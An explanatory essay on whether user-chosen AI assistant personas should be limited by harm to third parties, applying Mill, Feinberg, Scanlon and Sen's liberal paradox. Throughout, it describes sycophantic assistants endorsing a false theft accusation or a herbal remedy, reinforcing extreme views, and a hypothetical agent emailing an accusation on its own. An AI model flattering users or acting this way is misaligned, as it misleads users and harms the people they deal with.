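# Should user-selectable AI personalities be limited by harms to third parties?

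## What users can choose about an assistant's personality, and who else is affected

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Alexa+ converse with users, and several of the largest now let each user adjust how they sound. One person can get a warm, chatty assistant and another a dry, sarcastic one from the same model. A persona is the stable manner and attitude that an assistant shows a user, whether the developer set it, the user chose it or the software learned it from past chats. A persona setting is a control that lets the user deliberately change the persona, such as a preset, a scale or a written instruction.

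Developers present the choice as a matter of taste. OpenAI invites ChatGPT users to pick whichever style "feels most useful or enjoyable". People consult these assistants about their marriages, colleagues and politics, so the choice can also affect spouses and colleagues who had no say in it.

### How an assistant comes by its persona

In late 2026 a ChatGPT user can keep the Default style, which OpenAI describes as clear and neutral, or pick one of six presets: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Friendly is chatty and reflects the user's thoughts back, Candid gives blunt feedback and points out risks and gaps, and Cynical teases. The user can also set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the warmth setting with a request for job-interview tips. At More, the sample reply opens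 with "You've got this". At Less, it recommends company research and practised answers in a neutral tone, and OpenAI instructs that the reply should stay as long and complete as before.

OpenAI released the scales on 19 December 2025, about a month after the Professional, Candid and Quirky presets, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. ChatGPT's tone had caused trouble that year, including an April update that OpenAI withdrew for "excessive flattery", according to ForkLog's *OpenAI Introduces Personalization Features for ChatGPT*.

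OpenAI's sample replies suggest that the presets are meant to change ChatGPT's tone but not its advice. In one sample, a user writes that someone read their message an hour ago and asks whether they are overthinking it. Under Efficient, ChatGPT replies that the user is "assuming intent from silence". Under Friendly, it says they probably are overthinking it, adds that this is no moral failing and suggests setting the worry aside. Under Cynical, it compares the worry to a season's worth of plot twists. All three give nearly the same advice, that an hour of silence means nothing. But OpenAI picked these samples, so they are evidence of what it intends rather than of what the presets do in use. The broadcaster Kim Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, likewise told her readers that the settings change the tone and not the accuracy, but reported no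 test of this.

OpenAI also states that presets do not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows, and do not necessarily carry over into text it writes for the user to send. Someone who has selected Cynical and asks for an email to a landlord should get one in the tone the request calls for. Other people therefore usually deal with a user who has been talking to the persona, rather than with the persona itself.

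Rival products offer different choices. In February 2026, Amazon gave its voice assistant Alexa+ three styles called Brief, Chill and Sweet (Android Authority, *You can now set Alexa Plus to get right to the point*, 2026). It has since added Sassy, which uses sarcasm and bleeped swearing and is unavailable when Amazon's children's mode is on. Amazon builds each style from five dimensions, including emotional openness (reserved to enthusiastic) and directness (diplomatic to blunt). Microsoft (2025) came closer to offering a setting for disagreement when it gave its Copilot assistant a conversation style named real talk, which "challenges assumptions with care". Microsoft had withdrawn the style by March 2026 and told Windows Latest (2026) that it had only ever intended it as an experiment.

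Written instructions give users finer control than presets. Since January 2025, ChatGPT has had text boxes where users can describe the traits they want, how it should talk to them and any rules it should follow. One user's version may respond very differently from another's, which OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) called "very much by design". Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) announced that lasting instructions on style and tone, already available in Google Docs, would also work in Gmail, Drive, Chat, Sheets and Slides. Anthropic is dropping most of the ready-made styles for its assistant Claude, and its *Styles are moving to skills* suggests that users describe the tone they want in their instructions instead. Users can type requests that no ChatGPT preset offers by name, such as "take my side".

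Other products offer whole characters. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has persistent companion characters as well as conspiracy, unhinged, argumentative, romantic and therapist modes, according to *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a review by Common Sense Media, an American organization that rates media and technology for families. The reviewers used test accounts for ages 13 to 17 and found that the modes change content boundaries as well as tone. A conspiracy mode therefore changes more than an emoji setting does, although users select both in much the same way. The reviewers rated Grok's overall risk to young people "unacceptable".

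A persona can also form without anyone asking for it. ChatGPT's memory draws on past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and selects what is relevant to each reply. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* contrasts this with custom instructions, which the user writes. A background process that OpenAI named "dreaming" picks useful information out of old conversations. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the score on OpenAI's own measure of how well replies follow a user's preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. What ChatGPT remembers can override a preset. A user who selects Candid but once asked for encouragement may keep getting it, which is why Komando advised readers to delete such notes. Users can review and delete remembered details, but OpenAI warns that the list of sources under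 a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Users can hardly be said to have chosen a persona formed this way, so the argument for leaving their choices alone is weaker here.

Berrick and Gray (2025) distinguish personalization from personality in *Concepts in AI Governance*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy non-profit. Personalization covers features that adapt a system to an individual's preferences, behaviour, history or context, such as Copilot remembering a worker's recurring topics. Personality covers human-like traits and behaviours, such as being friendly, concise, humorous or sceptical. Anthropic's instruction that Claude should skip flattery, which applied to everyone who used the model, is an example of personality. They argue that personalization raises legal questions about privacy and consent, while personality raises legal questions about manipulation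 and emotional dependence. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. Setting warmth to More is a matter of personality, but an assistant that learns from two hundred chats that its user likes reassurance, and then supplies it, involves both.

### Warmth, agreeableness and sycophancy

Warmth is a friendly, empathetic tone. Agreeableness is how readily an assistant agrees with what its user says, affirms it or goes along with it. Sycophancy is agreement, affirmation or flattery that the evidence or the merits do not warrant. People often don't distinguish the three when they talk about "nice" chatbots, but the differences matter a great deal for the people around the user.

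Suppose a user writes that his brother borrowed $400 six months ago and has not paid it back, that he is right to be annoyed, and that he is going to tell the whole family his brother is a thief. An assistant might reply that chasing a brother for money is miserable and anyone would be annoyed, but that a late loan is not a theft, and ask whether he has requested the money back. This reply is warm but not sycophantic, because the annoyance it agrees with is fair. The assistant might instead reply, "Correct. He kept your money. Tell them." This reply is cold, but it is sycophantic about the accusation. A third reply might say how sorry the assistant is, how patient the user has been, and that the family deserves to know what his brother is really like, which would be both warm and sycophantic. If the brother had taken the money from a drawer, "thief" would be a fair word, and the curt reply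 would be agreeable without being sycophantic. The main risk to the brother is that the assistant endorses the accusation. Its tone matters less to him, except so far as warmth makes the endorsement more persuasive.

Some researchers draw these lines differently. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) define AI sycophancy as a tendency to validate, amplify or align with a user's assertions excessively or uncritically, whether those assertions concern facts, judgements or feelings. By this definition, gushing sympathy can be sycophantic even if the assistant endorses no claim about the world. They distinguish sycophancy from empathy, which aims at understanding another person, and note that a sycophantic reply can be free of factual errors.

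By these definitions, ChatGPT's scales look fairly harmless. One sets warmth and another enthusiasm, but none sets agreement. The settings that do affect agreement mostly reduce it: the Candid preset, the blunt end of Amazon's directness dimension, and Microsoft's abandoned real talk. But the way developers train assistants gives some reason to doubt that tone and agreement are separate inside a model. People rate sample replies, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies like the ones they rated highly. Du and colleagues note from earlier studies that people like agreement and praise, even from a computer and even when they can see that the praise is insincere. Training on people's ratings can therefore reward agreement at the expense of accuracy. Testing can show whether a user who turns up the warmth also gets more agreement.

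### How one user's choice reaches other people

Third parties are the people a user's choice of persona affects, other than the user and the developer. They include the brother and the relatives who hear that he is a thief. An externality is a cost or benefit to third parties that the person choosing does not take into account. For example, a factory owner pays for coal but not for the laundry that the smoke dirties. A good externality would occur if Candid talked the user out of his accusation, because the brother would benefit from a setting that the user probably picked for help with spreadsheets.

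A persona affects third parties through what the user does, unlike smoke, which drifts to the neighbours by itself. The setting changes what the user reads, which changes what he believes or feels. He then does something he would not otherwise have done, and someone else bears the result. Any of these links can fail. The user might dismiss the reply, or he might have called his brother a thief even without an assistant.

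Two observations by Du and colleagues help explain why the links might still hold. First, people often flatter each other in front of others, in meetings or at family gatherings, where bystanders can laugh at the flattery or object to it. An assistant flatters its user in private, and the person with most reason to object does not know that the conversation took place. Second, assistants tend to agree after the user has taken a position, so they usually reinforce a view the user already held.

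An assistant's persona most often affects third parties through the way the user treats a particular person. A manager might ask whether an employee's complaint is unreasonable, be told that it is, and stop listening to her. A woman might ask whether she owes a friend an apology and be told that she doesn't. The harm in such cases is usually small, but these situations come up daily, and the person harmed can be identified.

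An assistant's personality can also harm others through false beliefs that the user passes on. For example, a parent might suggest to a very agreeable assistant that a herbal remedy will clear a child's infection. If the assistant agrees, the parent might give the child the remedy and recommend it to other parents. Those parents did not choose the assistant's personality, and may not know that an assistant had any part in the advice.

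A third kind of harm, extremism and violence, is rarer and far more serious. Berrick and Gray describe how it could happen. Users bring their biases to a chatbot, the chatbot adopts the same worldview to suit them, and its validation then hardens that view, "heightening polarization and bolstering extreme perspectives", until some users act in ways that harm themselves or others. They class this as a risk of personalization rather than personality, which makes sense if the chatbot's memory is the cause, though a user could get the same result in a minute by writing an instruction. The brief doesn't estimate how often this happens. Harm this severe would matter even at a low rate, and an average over all users could easily hide it.

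The fourth route does not require any user to do anything noticeable. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, worried about assistants that close each user inside "a filter bubble of one". Even if no individual's views become extreme, she argued, slight effects could add up over a great many users and erode the shared truths a society depends on. For example, a quarrelling couple may each have an assistant that sides with them, and the same thing could happen with a few hundred million users on questions about elections and epidemics. Joshi offered no data for this argument. The harm she described would also be hard to act on, because each user can truthfully say that her own setting made no difference, and there may be no particular person who can show that he was worse off.

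Joshi nonetheless left the choice to users. She reasoned that firms have little to gain from making assistants that disagree with their users, and that a government requirement to present several perspectives would raise free speech problems. Beyond some minimum rules on transparency and manipulation, users would have to decide how much agreement to give up. This fits badly with her own worry, because if much of the harm from an agreeable assistant falls on other people, its user has the least reason to take that harm into account.

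### Three grounds for a limit

When do a persona's effects on people who did not choose it justify limiting what a user may choose? One option could be a fixed limit, meaning a rule of assistant behaviour that no persona setting can override. Others could be removing a setting or restricting who can switch it on, as with children and the Sassy setting.

People who favour such limits appeal to three different grounds, often at once. Suppose a man has instructed his assistant always to take his side, and he treats his partner a little worse after each session. The first ground for restricting him is harm to others, in this case his partner. If he is also making bad decisions and losing friends over them, the second ground is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The third is a meddlesome preference, which is a preference about how someone else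 lives, held by a person whose own interests are not at stake. His neighbour has one if she loses nothing but finds it contemptible that a grown man pays a machine to flatter him.

The grounds are easy to confuse because one persona can provoke all of them, and because a stock phrase such as "harmful to themselves and others" covers two. But they support different limits. Harm to the partner could justify a rule that binds the man even if he is content with his life. Anyone proposing a rule for his own good has to explain why someone else's judgement about his life should override his own. And if the neighbour's distaste counted as a reason, it would count just as much against Cynical, Sassy and any other persona that someone finds vulgar.

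## The argument from harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle is the best-known answer to the question of what can justify a limit. Neither the adult's own good nor other people's contempt for how he lives is a sufficient reason. Mill meant the principle to govern social pressure as well as law. Some acts hurt others without violating their legal rights, he wrote, and society may justly punish those "by opinion though not by law". The principle therefore also bears on a company's rules for its assistant, although a company that declines to offer a setting does not coerce anyone in the way a statute does.

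Mill also considered when words are harmful enough to punish. Poor people in his time accused corn dealers of keeping bread expensive to enrich themselves. In a passage quoted in The Spectator's *The tweet police*, Mill wrote that the press should be free to circulate the opinion that "corn-dealers are starvers of the poor", but that a person could justly be punished for voicing it to "an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer". The opinion is the same in both cases, but someone in the mob is likely to act on it before anyone has time to reply.

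Suppose the man who wants to tell his family that his brother is a thief over an unpaid $400 loan has instructed his assistant to take his side. If he is only grumbling, the assistant's agreement resembles the newspaper article in Mill's example, but if he writes that he has been drinking and is standing outside his brother's door, the same words resemble the speech to the mob. The example therefore favours a limit that depends on the user's situation over one that removes the persona. The newspaper comparison is a little generous to the assistant, since a corn dealer could write to the editor and the brother has no such chance to reply.

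### What counts as harm

Mill never defined harm precisely. Many later writers start from *Harm to Others* (1984), by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. For Feinberg, one person harms another only if he both sets back the other's interests and wrongs him. An interest is something a person has a stake in, such as his health, savings or reputation. Conduct wrongs someone if it is morally indefensible and violates his rights. A café owner who loses customers to a better café suffers a setback but no wrong. If a stranger wanders through her house while she is out and disturbs nothing, he wrongs her but may not set back any of her interests.

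By this definition, a false accusation of theft harms the brother because it damages his reputation and violates his right not to be slandered. A true accusation may damage his reputation just as badly without harming him in Feinberg's sense. If the assistant's agreement only makes the user colder, and he stops phoning, the brother loses something he valued but had no right to. Much of what an agreeable persona does to the people around a user is probably closer to this last case than to slander, so Feinberg's definition leaves it out.

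Feinberg treated offence, which includes disgust, embarrassment and annoyance, as a reason for legislation separate from harm, and gave it a volume of its own. Simester and von Hirsch, in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, ask whether offensive conduct must also be wrong and lead to harm before the law may forbid it. A neighbour who despises a man for having a machine flatter him has a weak complaint on any of these views, because she need not even witness it. She could claim to be harmed only if harm included every unfulfilled desire. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that a religious person who wants others to behave differently in private would then count as harmed whenever they did not. Amartya Sen's liberal paradox concerns how much weight such preferences deserve.

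Even with harm defined, the principle has two readings, as Duff and Marshall (2015) showed in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*. The first gives a reason to forbid conduct that is itself harmful, and the second to forbid conduct whenever doing so would efficiently prevent harm. For example, a driver who knows from tests that she drives safely a little over the legal alcohol limit endangers nobody, so only the second, preventive reading supports convicting her. A fixed limit on personas would similarly bind both the man with the brother and a nervous student who likes her assistant to gush over her before an exam. Scholars still disagree about which reading Mill intended, as *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* explains, and Duff and Marshall find a place for both. Without the preventive reading, it is hard to defend any rule that covers all users.

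Duff and Marshall insist on wrongdoing because criminal law condemns the people it punishes, but a fixed limit doesn't condemn anyone. If an assistant declines to call the brother a thief, the user can still call him one. A developer may therefore have reason to act on setbacks that are too slight or too blameless for a criminal court.

### Harm that passes through the user's own decision

An assistant that only talks cannot tell the relatives anything; only the user can, and he can choose not to. In 1972 the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of free expression on this point. He argued that a state's authority is legitimate only if its citizens could accept it while still seeing themselves as autonomous, that is, as deciding for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. Such people could not let the state keep an argument from them on the ground that it might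 persuade them. So the state cannot restrict speech on the ground that listeners will come to hold false beliefs, or that they will do something harmful because the speech convinced them it was worth doing. But Scanlon thought the state could restrict speech that supplies the means to do harm, such as an inventor's recipe for making nerve gas in a kitchen.

On this theory, if an assistant tells the man that his family deserves to know about his brother, he is responsible for what he does next, because the assistant has only given him a reason to act. Finding the home address of someone he has threatened is different because it gives him the means. The theory applies even when the speaker is a machine, since Scanlon was protecting the autonomy of listeners. It would also make a law against agreeable personas very hard to justify, however many users they misled.

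Scanlon later abandoned the theory. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he called his appeal to autonomy a mistake because it was "implausibly broad". It would seem to rule out laws against false advertising, for example, since these exist to stop people forming false beliefs. He now asks which interests a particular power to regulate would threaten. People have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, which a power to ban misleading political speech would plainly threaten but a power to police advertisements need not. He also distinguishes being responsible for one's opinions from being in a good position to form them. The man with the obliging assistant is responsible for his accusation, but an assistant that only supplies his side leaves him worse placed to judge it.

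It is unclear how this later view applies to personas. Scanlon still accepts his old principle for public discourse, which does not include advice about a brother. But he also thinks free expression protects people's interest in deciding how to conduct their private lives, so private advice is not simply a kind of advertising. A rule that assistants may not describe a late loan as theft looks fairly close to advertising law, because it concerns a specific falsehood in a commercial product. A government that decided which political opinions an assistant may agree with would have the power Scanlon feared. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still draws on the older argument to support broad tolerance of expression, while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

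Legal theorists face a similar problem with remote harms, which occur only if something else happens first. Duff and Marshall give the example of someone who leaves a gun in his car, where a thief might find it and later shoot somebody. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch would hold the gun's owner responsible for the shooting only if he had some "normative involvement" in it, for instance because he left the gun there to help or encourage the thief. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* uses the same idea against laws that punish begging on the theory that beggars signal to criminals that nobody polices the area, since the beggar has no part in the crimes.

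This idea helps to sort the replies an agreeable assistant might give. "Tell them" encourages the accusation, while sympathy about how miserable it is to chase a relative for money does not, even if it happens to leave the user angrier. An assistant may have no intentions of the kind that courts look for, but a company that keeps selling it after learning that it urges people on is more involved than a man who forgot his gun. The user is the one who slanders his brother, and it seems more natural to hold him responsible for that than for a setting he chose months earlier.

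Simester and von Hirsch add a further condition, which Ferzan (2013) describes in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*. A remote harm can justify a criminal ban only if a ban would be appropriate had the conduct caused that harm directly. They use this condition against the argument that drugs should be illegal because drug use undermines the work ethic, since laziness is not a crime. Sulking at one's partner and refusing to apologize to a friend are not crimes either, so on this view the state could not criminally ban a persona for encouraging them. A persona that encourages violence or fraud would meet the condition, because those are crimes.

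### Harmless alone, harmful together

Some effects on other people may be too small to matter when only one user causes them. Feinberg called a harm accumulative when many people's actions together cause it and no single action would be enough. Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* gives the example of car exhaust. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but many cars together can make the air unhealthy. Joshi worries that agreeable assistants could slowly erode shared truths, which would also be an accumulative harm.

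Kernohan argues that appealing to rights cannot justify protecting people from public harms of this kind, and that pollution rules should instead aim to prevent harm to people's interests. That is awkward for Feinberg's definition, because if no driver violates anyone's rights, no driver harms anyone in his sense. The same is true of a million users whose assistants make each of them slightly surer that they are right.

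Kagan (2011) examined cases in which many people together produce a bad result, although it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. He argued that there must be a threshold somewhere, and that each person runs a small risk of crossing it. Suppose that measles will infect 40 children at a school once 51 pupils are unvaccinated. A mother whose assistant agrees with her doubts about the vaccine refuses it without knowing how many other parents have done the same. If her refusal is equally likely to be any from the 1st to the 100th, it has a 1 in 100 chance of setting off the outbreak, and so causes 0.4 infections on average.

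Trust and shared standards of evidence have no such obvious threshold. Julia Nefsky objected to Kagan that in some cases one more act never makes a perceptible difference, however many came before it. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested looking at the group instead. In a remark that Vance (2025) quotes, he says a polluter can remind himself that he belongs to "a group who together do great harm". This explains how the users could be doing wrong together, but not how much any one of them should give up.

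Users can probably be asked to give up only a little to prevent harms that arise from many people's choices combined. Lichtenberg, in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, observes that nobody disputes the duty not to harm others, whereas people fear that duties to help will take over their lives. If ordinary habits count as harmful because of what everyone else is doing, the duty not to harm could do the same. Jubb doubts that people who contribute to a collective harm must always cover its costs, and thinks that people should have as much control over their liabilities as is compatible with others having the same. A ChatGPT user has very little control, because he cannot see how other people have set their assistants or whether their choices cancel out his own. It seems fair to ask him to put up with a less flattering default, or with a sentence about how his brother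 might see things. It is harder to justify making him give up a persona he likes because of what a million strangers do with theirs.

A driver controls only one car's exhaust, but a developer can change how its AI talks to every user with a single update, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. If a million slight nudges add up to a serious harm, the developer cannot claim that its own choice made no difference.

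### If almost anything counts as harm

These arguments assume that some conduct still counts as harmless. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, argued that in practice none does. In the 1960s, conservatives defended laws against pornography and homosexuality on moral grounds, and liberals replied that the law should leave harmless conduct alone. By the 1990s, conservatives were talking about harm too. Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their bars, and the mayor said people were voting for home values and children. New York cracked down on graffiti and begging on the theory that minor disorder leads to murder. Opponents pointed to other harms, such as those of the war on drugs. Harcourt argued that the harm principle was only ever a threshold, so once every side can show some harm, it gives no guidance on whose harm matters more.

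Such arguments would be easy to make about personas. An agreeable assistant might make its user a worse listener, but a Candid one might also teach him to be blunt with his mother, and a Cynical one might make him think less of his colleagues. Some definitions of harm would allow even more of these arguments. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom one person can harm another by denying him his due, even if this leaves him no worse off. If friends owe each other a fair hearing, many chats in which the assistant hears only the user's side could lead to harm in this sense.

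Harcourt considers two replies. One is to check the facts more strictly. When the American judge Frank Easterbrook struck down an ordinance against pornography, for example, he noted research linking violent sexual films to violent thoughts and asked how often those thoughts lead to violence. The other is to blame whoever does the damage directly, as opponents of gun control do. Harcourt answers that harm was never a purely factual matter. Mill, Feinberg and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart kept the concept narrow by relying on other values: human self-development for Mill, respect for persons for Feinberg, and the avoidance of suffering for Hart.

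Harcourt seems right, but this is a bigger problem for people who invoke harm without defining it than for Feinberg, whose definition explicitly requires that the conduct violate someone's rights. Coming to dislike one's colleagues does not violate theirs. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, also notes that there are many harm principles and that many objections apply only to some of them. But a principle like Feinberg's needs an account of what wrongs people. Ferzan complains that Simester and von Hirsch never provide one, and Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, doubts that any conception of harm yields a plausible principle. Still, nearly everyone agrees that slander, threats and fraud are wrongs, and a case against a persona can rest on those without settling the philosophical question.

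### When the assistant acts

An assistant that can act for its user may affect other people directly. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots, which work on a user's behalf between chats, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Personal users had generally needed a $100 plan before then. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. They will soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). When the journalist Casey Newton tried one, it declined a radio show request that clashed with his schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026).

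Suppose the man tells his Dot always to take his side, and it emails his brother to demand the $400 and calls him a thief. The man may never have decided to accuse him. One email is enough to do the damage, and the brother has the words in writing. Scanlon's early argument does not help either, because the email does not harm the brother by persuading him of anything.

Approval steps return the decision to the user. Keverenge reports that American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". But approving a finished message takes less thought than writing one, and an agreeable assistant might tell its user the message is perfectly fair.

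The television example also shows that a direct effect is not always a harm. The shop loses $300, but under its own policy it had no right to keep the money. OpenAI also describes a Dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps its user, the organizer, rearrange the shifts. If the Dot gave the worst shifts to whoever complained least, because its user liked an assistant that put him first, the volunteers would have a fair grievance. Testing is needed to find out whether persona settings affect such decisions.

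Feinberg wrote that bad luck can defeat a person's interests, but only human beings can "invade" them, alone or in groups and organizations. By that standard, the user who instructed a Dot or the company that built it has to answer for what it does. A fixed limit is also easier to defend for a Dot than for an assistant that only talks. Users would lose little that they had any right to under a rule that no persona setting can make an assistant threaten or deceive the people it writes to.

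### Four tests for a limit

Anyone who proposes a limit based on harm to others should first be able to say what other people would lose, such as money, safety or reputation, and why that loss would wrong them. They need not name the victims in advance, just as people can argue for measles vaccination without knowing which children would otherwise catch the disease. But a general sense that people are growing vainer is not enough to justify a limit.

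The persona must also cause the setback. Whether it does depends on what the same users would have done under the default persona. Quarrelsome people may prefer assistants that take their side, so a high rate of quarrels among those who choose such a persona proves little by itself.

The limit must be in proportion to the harm. Suppose ten million people use a persona, and it causes one in 100,000 of them to commit a serious assault. Those 100 assaults are a strong reason to act, but withdrawing the persona would also take it away from the 9,999,900 users it did not cause to assault anyone. A fixed limit that applied only when a user talked about hurting someone would not affect most of them, though it would miss attackers who never mentioned their plans. Harcourt hoped that the collapse of the harm principle would encourage people to count harm on both sides in this way, and to prefer remedies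 for particular harms over broad prohibitions.

Finally, there should be no milder remedy that works as well. In Feinberg's version of the harm principle, preventing harm is a good reason for a criminal law only if no other means is "equally effective at no greater cost to other values". For a persona, alternatives to a fixed limit include a different default, asking about the other person's side of the story, and existing laws against slander and assault. If asking about the brother's side prevented half of the false accusations and a fixed limit prevented nearly all of them, Feinberg's condition would not rule out the fixed limit. The decision would then depend on whether the additional protection was worth what users lost.

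## Sen's liberal paradox applied to persona choice

Under Mill's harm principle, a neighbour's distaste for a man's flattering assistant is no reason to take it away from him. Many economists instead start from the idea that one situation is better for society than another if everyone prefers it, whatever their reasons. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that this idea can conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom. The conflict, known as the liberal paradox, arises when people care about how others live.

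Sen's example of a personal matter was the colour of someone's walls. If you prefer pink to white, society should let you have pink, even if most people would rather see white. Choosing between ChatGPT's Friendly and Cynical presets looks like a similarly personal matter, so long as it harms nobody else.

### The theorem and its proof

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the possible situations and work out which is best for society. He set three conditions:

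- Unrestricted domain: the rule must give an answer whatever rankings people have, provided each person's own ranking is consistent.
- The Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, society should rank it higher.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of options. If Ben has the final say over a pair, society ranks the one he prefers higher, whatever anyone else thinks.

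Minimal liberalism is a weak condition, since most liberals would want everyone to make hundreds of private decisions for themselves. Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions.

A rule has to work for every set of rankings, so one set for which it fails is enough for a proof. Take four different options, w, x, y and z. A has the final say between x and y, and B between z and w. A ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and B ranks them y, z, w, x.

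1. A prefers x to y and has the final say, so society ranks x above y.
2. Both prefer y to z, so the Pareto condition puts y above z.
3. B prefers z to w and has the final say, so society ranks z above w.
4. Both prefer w to x, so the Pareto condition puts w above x.

The ranking is circular, so whichever option society picks, another ranks above it. In a society of more than two people, the proof works if everyone else also prefers y to z and w to x. If A's pair and B's pair have one option in common, three options are enough to make the ranking circular. If the pairs are identical, the ranking contradicts itself whenever A and B disagree.

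Replacing personal choice with vetoes would not avoid the problem. Curello and Sinander study rules under which society may rank certain options above others only if everyone consents (*The preference lattice*, 2020). A cautious regulator might want such a rule for risky personas. Suppose society needs everyone's consent to rank either y or w above either x or z. With the same rankings as before, A does not consent to putting y above x, and B does not consent to putting w above z. So x stays above y and z above w, and the two unanimous preferences complete the same circle. Curello and Sinander find that an acceptable rule can satisfy some constraints of this kind, but only those that meet strict requirements.

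### Ann, Ben and a flattering persona

Sen illustrated the theorem with a single copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lascivious acquaintance enjoy it. The acquaintance would like to read it, but would like it even more if the prude had to read it.

Now suppose that Ann and Ben share a flat, and a company offers them one free trial of a flattering persona. In x Ann uses it, in y Ben uses it, and in z nobody does. Ann would prefer that nobody use it, but if someone must, she would rather it were her, because she thinks she would resist the flattery and Ben would not. She ranks the outcomes z, x, y, from best to worst. Ben thinks Ann is too hard on herself, so he would most like her to use it. Failing that, he would rather use it himself than waste the trial, so he ranks them x, y, z.

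It seems obvious that Ann and Ben should each decide whether to use the persona. Ann then has the final say between x and z, and Ben between y and z.

1. Ann prefers z to x, so society ranks nobody using the persona above Ann using it.
2. Ben prefers y to z, so society ranks Ben using it above nobody using it.
3. Both prefer x to y, so society ranks Ann using it above Ben using it.

Society therefore ranks x above y, y above z and z above x. If Ben gets the trial, both of them would rather Ann had it. If Ann gets it, she is using a persona she does not want. If nobody gets it, society has overruled Ben on a matter that was his to decide.

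Software is rarely as scarce as a single copy of a book, but the paradox doesn't depend on scarcity. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described two people who each choose white or yellow for their own bedroom walls. If white becomes a plain assistant and yellow a flattering one, and Ann and Ben can each have either, Gibbard's rankings look like this:

| Ann's assistant | Ben's assistant | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
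| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Plain | 1st | 4th |
| Flattering | Plain | 2nd | 2nd |
| Plain | Flattering | 3rd | 3rd |
| Flattering | Flattering | 4th | 1st |

Ann prefers a plain assistant for herself whatever Ben does, and Ben prefers a flattering one for himself whatever Ann does. If each chooses their own assistant, they end up in the third row. But both prefer the second row, where each has the assistant they don't want for themselves, because each cares more about what the other uses. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each person makes the choice that is better for them whatever the other does, yet both would prefer another possible result.

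Few real disagreements about personas are likely to look like this. If Ben put himself first and ranked the trial outcomes y, x, z, he and Ann would no longer agree that x is better than y, and he could use the persona. In a society of millions, the Pareto condition would not apply if even one person disagreed or did not care. Sen proved that no rule handles every case, but a sensible rule might still handle nearly all of them. The example is still a useful warning about surveys. A company that asked Ann and Ben would find that both preferred the second row to the third, but it would be absurd to swap their settings on that basis.

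### Preferences that should not count

Sen's own solution, published in 1976, limits the Pareto condition. Suzumura (2007) reconstructs it in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. Sen distinguished what a person prefers from what she wants society to take into account. Suppose Ann wants her preferences to count only if they are compatible with what everyone has decided about their own personal matters. She has decided on z over x, and Ben has decided on y over z, which together rank y above x. Ann still prefers x to y, but she doesn't want that preference to count. The preference for x over y therefore no longer counts as unanimous, and society chooses y, so Ben uses the persona.

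The result is the same if Ben holds back his preference instead. Sen proved that one person holding back is enough to avoid the paradox, because unanimity requires everyone. That person keeps the final say over her own assistant and, as Suzumura puts it, "need not die a martyr" for her liberalism. A well-informed umpire could even work out for her which preferences to hold back. In the four-row version, the solution leaves Ann with a plain assistant and Ben with a flattering one, which is surely the right outcome.

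It does not always give such a clear answer. In the abstract example, the result can be x if A holds back, z if B does, and a tie between x and z if both do. The result also depends on how the umpire fills in the gaps. If nobody is willing to hold back, the paradox remains. Someone designing a rule could discount Ann's preference without her agreement, but would then have to say which preferences to discount.

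In 1975 the mathematician Julian Blau offered a criterion for meddling. In Suzumura's account of it, a person is a meddler if she opposes someone else's choice about his own affairs more strongly than she cares about her own choice. Rankings alone are enough to identify a meddler. Ann ranks z and x, the pair she decides, next to each other, and z and y, the pair Ben decides, at opposite ends. Ben likewise ranks his own pair next to each other and Ann's pair at opposite ends. Both are therefore meddlers, and the circle arises only when both are.

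Blau's criterion explains the paradox well, but a rule that applied only in a society without meddlers would be strange. People need protection for their private choices mainly because others want to interfere with them. It makes more sense to let Ann think what she likes about Ben's assistant and give her opinion no weight.

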